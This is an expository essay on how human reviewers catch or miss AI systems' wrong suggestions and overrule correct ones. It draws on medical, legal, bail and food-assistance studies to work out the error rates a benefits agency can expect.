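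Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure how much an AI model's errors overlap with clinicians' errors before adopting it. Clinicians record their diagnoses without seeing the model's, the model diagnoses the same cases, and evaluators count how often each is wrong alone and how often both are wrong. In their made-up example, the clinician is wrong in 9.5 percent of 1,000 cases and the model in 7.5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 percent of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5 percent, about twice as many. Two models with 90 percent accuracy could share very different numbers of errors with clinicians, and the one that fails on different cases from the clinicians is much more useful to them.

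Showing that errors are independent takes a lot of data. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. They calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass that test in only 3 percent of 1,000-case audits and 60 percent of 20,000-case audits. Most agencies will never check that many files, so they should probably plan for some shared errors.

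Measurements of people and language models support this. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people's errors were positively correlated with the models', quite strongly on forecasting questions and more modestly on predictions about social science studies. Prompting the models to reason differently from people did not reliably remove the correlation. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that people's errors become more similar to the model's when they have its help. So if an agency tests its caseworkers without the checker and finds that their errors overlap little with the checker's, it may lose some of that independence once it shows them the checker's answers.

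### Two standards of success

So far the comparison has been with the AI working alone. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) gives two standards for when oversight might count as successful. One is that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and the other is that they do no worse than the person alone.

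A reviewer can easily pass one standard and fail the other. Reviewers who follow the AI on some files and their own judgment on others, with no sense of which is right, will end up with an accuracy between the AI's and their own unaided accuracy. The combination will then beat whichever of the two is less accurate and lose to the other. To pass both standards, the reviewer has to know, at least some of the time, whether to trust the AI or their own judgment.

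Schlicker and colleagues saw both failures in one experiment. They asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI, whose accuracy they lowered in steps from 90 percent to zero. When the AI was 90 percent accurate, the participants got 81 percent right, so they failed the first standard. As the AI got worse, they passed the first standard by doing better than it did, but failed the second because they did worse than participants who had classified the same recordings before seeing its answers. Each step had only ten recordings, so the percentages are rough.

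For the benefits agency, the careful reviewer's 6.8 percent error rate is lower than the checker's 10 percent. But if caseworkers would get 5 percent wrong without the checker, applicants were better off before the agency bought it. An agency should therefore apply the second standard before adding a suggestion system if its caseworkers currently decide, and the first if it would otherwise let the system decide.

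Slightly lower accuracy than the person would achieve alone may be acceptable if the system saves enough time. Lijo gives the example of a tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. The tool saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

### A simulation of AI review in food assistance

The American food assistance program, SNAP, shows how the calculation works when the AI does the searching. From October 2027, a new federal law is due to make states pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate is 6 percent or higher. That rate is the money they overpay or underpay as a share of all benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses federal records of past errors to simulate ways to lower it.

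In the simulated arrangement, a caseworker decides first. An AI then reads the file and flags possible mistakes, and an experienced reviewer checks each flag before the money goes out. Chohlas-Wood assumes that the AI flags 80 percent of the errors it could detect from the file, that 80 percent of its flags are real, and that reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors they check. A check takes 5 minutes and a reviewer costs $40 an hour. The AI can't flag income that the applicant never reported.

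Under these assumptions, 100 flags take about $333 of staff time and lead to 64 corrections, or a little over $5 each. That is less than a tenth of what the careful reviewer's corrections cost, mainly because four out of five flags point to a real error, so the reviewer no longer searches through nine correct answers to find one wrong one. The break-even condition is also very easy to meet. Reviewers correct more errors than they add as long as their catch rate is more than a quarter of the rate at which they wrongly act on false flags. The simulation assumes that they never do so and that false flags only take up their time. This is too generous, but even if reviewers wrongly changed half the cases with false flags, they would add 10 errors and correct 64.

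Chohlas-Wood compares this method with a statistical model that picks out risky cases for reviewers to search, and with a combination in which reviewers check the flags first and then search risky cases that weren't flagged. Twenty-seven jurisdictions start at or above 6 percent, and how many fall below it depends on how often reviewers correct a real error that the AI has flagged.

| Real flagged errors corrected | AI flags only | AI flags and risk model |
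|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 24 |
| 80% (main assumption) | 19 | 26 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

The risk model alone gets 25 jurisdictions below the threshold. This result does not depend on how often reviewers correct flagged errors, because reviewers using the risk model do not see flags. Under the main assumption, the combination does slightly better than the risk model, which typically costs about seven times as much. If reviewers correct 60 percent of flagged errors, the combination gets one fewer jurisdiction below the threshold, because a flagged case gets no further search even when the reviewer fails to correct the flagged error.

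Nobody has yet shown that an AI can flag these errors as reliably as the simulation assumes. The results depend even more on which errors the AI can detect than on how well reviewers respond. AI flags alone are enough for only 14 jurisdictions if the AI detects a narrower set of errors, but for all 27 if it detects a broader set. The underlying records also cover only households that receive benefits, so a state could get its payment error rate below 6 percent without finding any of the families it had wrongly refused.

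## How often reviewers miss wrong suggestions

The careful reviewer in the earlier calculations caught half of the checker's errors, but that figure was invented for the example. Researchers have measured catch rates mostly in medicine. In most of their experiments, reviewers let through between 40 and 80 percent of the wrong suggestions, though in some settings they did much better.

### Catch rates among doctors

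The most recent measurement comes from the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues. The AI's accuracy was 90 percent in the first block of ten recordings, then 60, 50 and finally 0 percent. By the last block, the participants' accuracy had fallen to 58 percent. Because every suggestion in that block was wrong and the only possible answers were normal and abnormal, participants were right whenever they rejected a suggestion. They therefore caught 58 percent of the wrong suggestions, which is a poor result, since random guessing would catch 50 percent.

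The first block is closer to the benefits agency's situation, but it contained only one wrong suggestion, which is too few to calculate a useful catch rate. Participants were 81 percent accurate in that block, which was lower than the AI's accuracy, so they must have rejected some correct suggestions.

Few participants realized that the system was failing. Afterwards, 6 of the 48 (12.5 percent) mentioned without prompting that it had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. An agency that relies on its caseworkers to report a broken checker may therefore not learn of the problem for a long time.

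In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the mismatch and how much from the wrong advice. The AI also got worse faster and more completely than most real systems do.

Radiologists did worse in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), described in *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. To build trust, the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

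| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column gives the catch rates. The most experienced group caught more than twice as many errors as the least experienced, but still missed over half. The scale has several categories, so some radiologists may have rejected a wrong suggestion but then chosen another wrong rating. Sánchez also warns against applying these figures directly to clinics, because the study's suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real systems and no patient depended on the answers.

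A catch rate is easier to judge when compared with how the same people perform without AI. Taib and colleagues (2026), also described by Sánchez, had ten British breast-screening readers interpret 60 exams with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 percent when they worked alone and 39 percent when they had the AI. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

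Doctors seem to do better with electrocardiograms, tracings of the heart's electrical activity that computers have long interpreted. *Black Box Warning* (2023), an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases. These errors led to unnecessary drug treatment in 10 percent of cases.

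When a checker is 90 percent accurate, a caseworker who catches 20 percent of its errors reduces total errors only if they wrongly change fewer than about 2 in 100 of its correct answers. The limit rises to about 6 in 100 for a caseworker who catches 58 percent of the errors, and to about 8 in 100 for one who catches 75 percent.

### Advice on harder questions

Reviewers of language models often have to check a whole line of reasoning rather than a narrow question such as whether a heart sound is normal. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this kind of review in a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ChatGPT-4o recommendations that the physicians could consult or ignore. Half the physicians got the recommendations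 unchanged, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The average score was 84.9 percent with sound advice and 73.3 percent with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases with sound advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice.

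These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because half the cases in the flawed group came with good advice. If physicians in that group matched the other group on those cases, they were right on only about 62 percent of the cases with wrong advice, or about 54 percent using the adjusted difference. Both estimates of the catch rate are close to the 58 percent in the heart-sound experiment.

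All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically, so, as Sánchez points out, the trial can't measure how much the course helped. But the results do show that an agency shouldn't expect a course like this to stop reviewers from missing wrong suggestions.

In a larger experiment, Morey, Rayo and Woods tested AI that helps nurses recognize patients who are about to need emergency care (*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, 2025). According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten cases and rated their concern from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and lab results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the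 AI's predicted chance of an emergency, its notes on the relevant data, both or neither.

Accurate predictions improved the participants' performance by 50 to 60 percent, while the most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100 percent. The university doesn't define these percentages. Since good performance meant more concern about emergencies than about stable patients, a fall of more than 100 percent presumably means that participants worried more about stable patients than about emergencies. Participants didn't accept or reject suggestions, so the experiment doesn't measure how often reviewers catch wrong ones. It shows that bad predictions can hurt performance more than good ones help it, though this matters less if bad predictions are rare.

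### Why reviewers go along with wrong suggestions

*Anchoring* is the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and move too little from it. A caseworker who opens a file marked "not eligible" may look for the reason and think a payslip slightly over the limit explains it. If the file had arrived unmarked, the caseworker might have noticed that the payslip included a one-off bonus. In the Ohio State experiment, the prediction appeared as a solid red bar and had far more influence than the AI's notes on the data, even when the notes didn't support the prediction.

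Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, though. Half of Schlicker and colleagues' participants recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's, and overall they did no better than the others. General practitioners diagnosing skin lesions also answered first in the pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021). After they saw wrong advice, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, because some doctors gave up a right answer they had already reached.

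Reviewers also put in less effort once they have an answer. *Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and colleagues, who studied automation in aviation and concluded that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to process all the information they have. This could explain the cancers that the British readers missed with AI, because an unmarked screen gives a reader little reason to keep looking. Eye tracking showed that wrong prompts changed how these readers looked at the images, so the AI affected their search as well as their final judgment.

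Some of this loss of effort is intended, because the checker would save no time if caseworkers worked out every application as thoroughly as before. The agency wants them to do the work only when the suggestion is wrong, but they can't tell whether it is wrong until they have done some of the work.

Even a reviewer who works out their own answer may trust the AI's answer more. In the heart-sound experiment, the participants who answered first became less confident in their own answers as the AI deteriorated, although those answers were as accurate as before. Their confidence had dropped by the third block, but participants' trust in the AI had not clearly dropped until the fourth, when the AI was wrong every time. Even then, average trust had fallen only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves when they disagreed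 with the AI because they had been told it was 96 percent accurate in earlier tests.

The general practitioners, however, became slightly more confident after wrong advice, by 5.7 points, even as their diagnoses got worse. An agency therefore can't find missed errors by asking caseworkers which decisions they feel unsure about.

### Why experience with the system may not help

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether reviewers discover a bad system by seeing how its suggestions turn out. In the study, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The classification was meaningless, since 70 percent of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. The physicians saw the outcome immediately after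 each decision.

On average, they gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others. At the end they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

Physicians who followed the AI's labels produced evidence that seemed to support them. At these rates, a typical physician would treat about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and about 17 of the others. About 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover, including some who were not treated. A physician who counted recoveries would conclude that the AI was right. The physician could see the error only by comparing recovery rates among treated patients, which were the same in both groups.

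In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 68 for one group and 47 for the other.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following an official classification may be reasonable when a doctor knows nothing else about the disease, and their physicians had no medical history or other clues. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary medicine. But caseworkers at the benefits agency would get even less feedback than these physicians did. A caseworker who refuses an applicant on the checker's advice usually never finds out whether that person qualified.

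Experience may even make reviewers worse at finding errors, if their skills fade as Bainbridge described. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies. They found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of procedures in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of the procedures they did without AI in the three months afterwards. This comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in which patients came in.

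### Why rarer errors can lower the catch rate

Psychologists who study visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Someone checking X-rays of luggage, for example, is more likely to overlook a weapon if hardly any bags contain one. People give up on each image sooner and want stronger evidence before they report anything. Reviewers probably also miss a larger share of an AI system's wrong suggestions as the system improves and those suggestions become rarer.

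Part of the effect is a sensible response to the numbers. Suppose a caseworker notices something odd, such as an unusual income figure, in 60 percent of the files the checker gets wrong and 5 percent of the files it gets right.

| In 1,000 files | 90% accurate checker | 99% accurate checker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions that look odd | 60 of 100 | 6 of 10 |
| Correct suggestions that look odd | 45 of 900 | about 50 of 990 |
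| Share of odd-looking files where the checker is wrong | 57% | 11% |

A caseworker who changes the answer whenever a file looks odd will be right more often than wrong with the 90 percent accurate checker, but wrong about eight times in nine with the 99 percent accurate one. A caseworker who learns this will stop acting on weak signs and wait for strong ones, so the catch rate will fall from 60 percent to the share of errors that come with a strong sign. Telling caseworkers to be more vigilant won't fix this, because most of the answers they changed would have been correct. They would need a quick way to investigate, such as a phone call to the applicant.

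Time has a similar effect. In Lijo's model, the best amount of checking leaves 0.85 percent of cases wrong with either system, so the reviewer catches about 92 percent of wrong suggestions with the first and only 15 percent with the second. The reviewer stops because more checking isn't worth the time, not because of laziness or bias.

A reviewer's first impression also depends on how rare errors are. Dratsch and colleagues gave their radiologists ten correct suggestions in a row to make the system credible. If errors are scattered at random, the first ten suggestions would all be correct for about 35 percent of new caseworkers using a 90 percent accurate checker, and for about 90 percent of those using a 99 percent accurate one. Schlicker and colleagues note that staying vigilant is especially hard after a system has performed flawlessly.

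The medical experiments are an imperfect guide to how often reviewers would miss the errors of a 90 percent accurate system. In most of them, the AI was wrong in 30 to 100 percent of the test cases, and reviewers who see an error in only one file out of ten may catch a smaller share of the errors. Professionals may also take more care with real patients than with test cases, and so catch more. The first effect seems more important to me, but the agency could only find out by measuring how many errors reviewers miss in its own queue.

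### Where reviewers caught most of the mistakes

The most encouraging evidence comes from a task that resembles benefits work. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff made because the defendant never responded. In debt cases, the court is still supposed to check that the plaintiff's papers meet the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant the researchers built for the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, whose staff receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year. The assistant uses a language model to check seven requirements, such as whether the plaintiff sued within the time limit, and links each answer to the relevant passage in the filings.

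The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 real cases, with up to 10 minutes per case. Only some had the assistant. The assistant's own accuracy ranged from 87 to 98 percent depending on the requirement, so this study is the closest match here to a 90 percent accurate system.

The students who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes. For each requirement, they accepted only a few wrong recommendations on questions that unaided students had answered correctly. Averaged over the seven requirements, students were right about 94 percent of the time with the assistant and 88 percent without it, and they were about 26 percent faster with it.

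Catching many of an assistant's errors doesn't guarantee a large improvement in accuracy, because reviewers can also change correct recommendations to wrong ones. The assistant alone was right about 93 percent of the time, and the students improved on that by only about one point. In 1,000 answers, the assistant would make about 73 errors and the students would end up with about 63. If the students corrected at least half of the 73, at least 26 of the 63 were new. Some of these may have come from unfinished questions, which the researchers counted as "satisfied", but the rest were correct recommendations that students had changed.

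Still, these students caught errors far better than the radiologists did, most likely because they could check the answers. If the assistant gives the date of the last payment, a student can click the link and read the date in the filing. A radiologist who doubts a suggested rating has to judge the mammogram again, which is as hard as the first time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, reports that people defer to automated output more as it becomes harder to verify. The difficulty of checking may also explain why the AI's notes didn't help the nurses in the Ohio State experiment. The notes pointed to relevant data, but the data didn't settle whether a patient was about to get worse.

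The assistant also broke each requirement into narrow yes-or-no questions and answered them separately, so a student could see which step was wrong. A caseworker who sees only "not eligible" has to work out whether the mistake is in the income, the household size or the rule.

Working conditions probably mattered too. The court's own staff spend about four minutes on a case and don't use the explicit checklist that the students had. In a sample of 92 requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough that the court should have refused judgment, but the court had granted all six. Without AI, the students caught 8 of the 11 such defects in their cases. The court staff have far more experience, so the students probably did better because they had more time, used the checklist and knew that someone was measuring their work. The students also used the assistant for only one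 session, and might become less careful after months of seeing mostly correct answers.

For the benefits agency, this suggests the catch rate will vary with the type of file. Caseworkers can easily check a salary against a payslip, but a forecast of what a self-employed applicant will earn is harder to check. Suppose they catch 80 percent of the 40 errors among ordinary applicants and 25 percent of the 60 errors among the self-employed. They would catch 47 of the 100 errors, close to the careful reviewer's 50 percent. But 45 of the 53 remaining errors would affect the self-employed, who are only a tenth of the applicants.

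### Whether the problem is peculiar to machines

These experiments may only show how much harm wrong information does, whatever its source. A doctor may also fail to correct a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter. To show that machines are a special problem, a study has to compare wrong advice from a machine with the same wrong advice from a person. Most of the experiments here compared wrong machine advice only with correct advice or no advice.

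One study that did make this comparison, *Do as AI say* (2021), supports the objection. In Sánchez's summary, Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Similarly, the attitudes toward AI of the physicians treating the invented disease made no detectable difference to how closely they followed its labels.

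The experiment by Gaube and colleagues changed only the name of the adviser. Real AI systems differ from human advisers in other ways that could affect reviewers. For example, they may have a published accuracy figure or a long run of correct answers. They also repeat the same mistake in every office that uses them.

If the objection is right, warning caseworkers about AI won't help much, and neither will having a junior colleague draft the suggestions, unless the colleague makes fewer mistakes or ones that are easier to spot. The agency would do better to show caseworkers the payslip and the rule behind each answer, and to avoid showing them the kinds of suggestions that are often wrong and that they can't check.

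## How often reviewers overrule correct suggestions

A reviewer can also make an accurate system worse by rejecting its correct suggestions. The earlier calculations used made-up wrongful override rates of 2 and 5 percent. Researchers rarely report this rate for real reviewers, but two experiments from the previous section allow a rough estimate. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, the AI got nine of the first ten recordings right and the participants averaged about eight. The participants overruled 10 percent of the AI's correct suggestions if none of them caught its one mistake, and 21 percent if all of them did. The law students who checked default judgments spoiled only about 3 percent of their assistant's correct answers if they corrected half of its mistakes, partly by leaving questions unfinished.

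To improve on a 90 percent accurate system, a reviewer who wrongly overrules 3 percent of its correct answers has to catch more than 27 percent of its errors, which is realistic. A reviewer who wrongly overrules 10 percent has to catch more than 90 percent of the errors, which almost nobody in these experiments did.

### What happens on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. More than 95 percent of the arrangements were suggestion systems, in which a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

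The experiments used different scoring, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). The last column of the table gives each result in points on a test with a standard deviation of 10.

| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | On such a test |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 6.4 points better |
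| The better of person and AI | −0.23 | 2.3 points worse |
| The same, where the person was stronger | +0.46 | 4.6 points better |
| The same, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | 5.4 points worse |

So people usually did better with AI than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came from experiments in which the AI alone did better than the people alone. If the agency's caseworkers get 15 percent of applications wrong and its checker gets 10 percent wrong, these averages suggest that caseworkers using the checker would get between 10 and 15 percent wrong.

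Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two tasks from a single study, both with an AI that was 73 percent accurate. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent accurate with the AI. In every 100 reviews, they must have overruled at least four of the AI's correct answers, and more if they corrected any of its 27 mistakes. People identifying birds were 81 percent accurate alone and 90 percent accurate with the AI, so in every 100 images they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes. The researchers explain the difference by proposing that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. This is plausible, but the pooled results can't confirm it.

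Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a successor that covers generative AI, used AI agents to find and read the studies, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53). Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (−0.35). The two sets of studies hardly overlap, which makes the agreement between them more convincing. But the results vary widely between experiments, so an agency can't estimate its own loss from the average.

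Medicine shows much the same pattern. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that a clinician working with AI rarely outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians with a language model did not always do better than the model alone. In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the journal JAMA that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, a physician who corrects it will probably make care worse. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) notes that most of the evidence for this comes from simulated exams, and that two of the four authors have financial interests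 in AI companies.

Some recent studies are exceptions. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people working with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone, and people improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve by itself. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who had the final say over a language model's stock orders did about 10 percent better than whichever did better alone, the person or the model.

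Reviewers may do better when they find out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. With that feedback, humans and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (+0.12), and without it slightly worse (−0.17), though both estimates are uncertain. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (+0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so something else about the studies may explain the difference. If feedback is the cause, the benefits agency is at a disadvantage, because its caseworkers get so little of it.

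### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), first circulated in 2023, is the most detailed study of how experts combine AI advice with their own judgment. In its experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. Along with the X-ray, they saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

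The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18 percent closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, or when the radiologist had been unsure. They reduced accuracy when the AI was unsure, or when the radiologist had confidently and correctly ruled out an abnormality.

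Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own view, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it was based largely on the same image they had read. If a faint smudge raises both the radiologist's and the AI's estimate of the chance of disease, the radiologist counts the smudge twice. In the researchers' model, this double counting is why AI advice can make a diagnosis worse. A radiologist who made only the first mistake would still benefit from the AI, but less than they could.

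All the radiologists had studied the AI's performance figures and 50 worked examples before starting, and only 16 percent thought it was inaccurate. So a briefing on the checker's accuracy probably won't be enough to make caseworkers use it well.

Other experiments suggest that the problem is partly how people judge their own ability. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that participants gave AI advice too little weight, and a fact-checking experiment in Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) traced this underweighting largely to participants' overconfidence in their own judgment. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the data on the 227 radiologists and found that among those with similar accuracy, the ones whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI. In-Mind adds that people who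 are responsible for a decision feel they ought to contribute something to it, a motive that has little to do with evidence.

A reviewer who overrules correct suggestions may also follow bad ones too readily, as doctors did in the previous section. Reviewers who can't tell good suggestions from bad will make both errors, and telling them to be more skeptical or more trusting mostly exchanges one error for the other.

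### Bail judges who overrode the algorithm

In many US courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will misbehave if released before trial, and a judge decides whether to follow its recommendation. The judges' accuracy is hard to measure because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed a way to estimate it without those missing outcomes.

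NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events, though the researchers call their evidence on these reasons suggestive. The judges all worked in one US city, so the one-in-ten figure may not hold elsewhere. Still, an agency that gives every caseworker the same power to override should expect some to use it much better than others.

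Whether an official follows a recommendation also depends on who will get the blame. Albright (2023) studied a natural experiment in Kentucky, where bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendations protected judges from blame if a release went wrong. But judges differed in how closely they followed the recommendations, which widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. Overrides can therefore introduce unequal treatment of people with the same score.

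### Whether the label "AI" makes experts resist

If people distrust algorithms as such, they should correct a grade more when they believe a machine gave it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's work with a grade of 5 out of 10. Some were told that a colleague had given the grade, and the others that an AI system had. A checklist marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair grade, which was 8 in the version where 5 was too harsh and 2 in the version where it was too lenient.

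Teachers corrected overly harsh grades less when they thought an AI had given them. Their final grades were about 1.6 points from the fair grade with the AI label and about 1.4 points when they thought a colleague had done the grading. After statistical adjustment, that distance was 22 percent larger with the AI label. When the original grade was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that teachers take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence.

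Every grade in this experiment was wrong, so it can't show how often teachers overrule correct ones. But it is evidence against the idea that experts resist anything from a machine. This result is worrying for the benefits agency, because a wrongful refusal is the harsh kind of error, and caseworkers who reacted like these teachers would be slower to correct it if it came from the checker.

### Tools that go unused

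Accuracy does not improve if reviewers never look at the system's suggestions. If caseworkers get 15 percent of applications wrong and ignore a checker that gets 10 percent wrong, the agency pays for the checker and still makes 150 errors in every 1,000 applications.

In the TRICORDER trial, reported in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) tested a stethoscope whose AI looks for signs of heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and valve disease in a 15-second recording. They randomly assigned 96 British general practices to receive the device and training, and 109 to carry on as before. After 12 months, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses was 6 percent lower in the practices with the device, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

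The practices with the device had about 702,000 registered patients but recorded only 12,725 examinations with it. According to *From AI hype to measurable clinical impact*, five practices supplied 35 percent of the readings, so the other 91 averaged fewer than two a week. The article attributes the low use to the lack of a direct connection to patients' electronic records. Medicine Today's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* reports that use fell over time and that many practices rarely used the device or stopped using it.

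The British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* explains that the researchers meant the device for patients with symptoms, so some of the low use was appropriate. Detection was higher among patients whom clinicians examined with it. Early headlines relied on that comparison, and StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) cites one newspaper's report that these patients were twice as likely to receive a heart failure diagnosis. But clinicians chose whom to examine and may have picked the people who seemed most likely to be ill. Only the comparison between randomly assigned practices shows the effect of supplying the device, and it didn't show this benefit.

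### When an override is right

The strongest reason to let people override an AI system is that they sometimes have information the system lacks. In the X-ray experiment, clinical history reduced the radiologists' errors by 4 percent, while the AI's predictions did not reduce them on average. The best bail judges also seem to have used information that the algorithm didn't have. Similarly, a caseworker who knows that the local factory closed last week can tell that last month's payslip is a poor guide to next month's income.

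Other overrides are about values. When Goulas and colleagues invited the teachers to comment, about three quarters of those who voiced reservations about AI grading said that it ignores individual circumstances, such as illness or an abusive home. One asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if held back a year. Any test of accuracy would count a higher grade for that child as an error, but the teacher is considering the consequences for the child, which the test leaves out. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly point out that rare but very serious mistakes can justify keeping a person in the process even when the AI is more accurate on average.

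The evidence on bail is hard to interpret because judges may consider things other than risk. If a judge releases defendants with small children whatever their risk, the judge's overrides will look random on a measure of risk. Poor results alone don't show whether the judge was careless or humane, and an agency needs some way to tell.

An assessment of how often reviewers overrule correct suggestions can start with the share of overrides that turn out to be right. The table uses the two reviewers from the earlier calculations and adds a third who changes 70 of the 1,000 answers at random.

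| | Careful | Hasty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides that corrected an error | 50 | 30 | 7 |
| Overrides that spoiled a correct answer | 18 | 45 | 63 |
| Share of overrides that were right | 74% | 40% | 10% |

Fewer than half of the hasty reviewer's overrides were right, so overall they added errors. But they were still right four times as often as chance. That makes the reviewer's doubts a good reason to phone the applicant, though not to change the answer straight away.

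The agency can then separate overrides based on a new fact from those based on a second look at the same form. Suppose 20 of the hasty reviewer's 75 overrides followed a phone call and 18 of those were right, while only 12 of the other 55 were. If the agency accepted only the first group, it would make 84 wrong decisions in 1,000, compared with 115 if it accepted all 75 overrides and 100 with no review. The agency can make this comparison only if caseworkers record their reasons when they override the system, before anyone knows the outcome.

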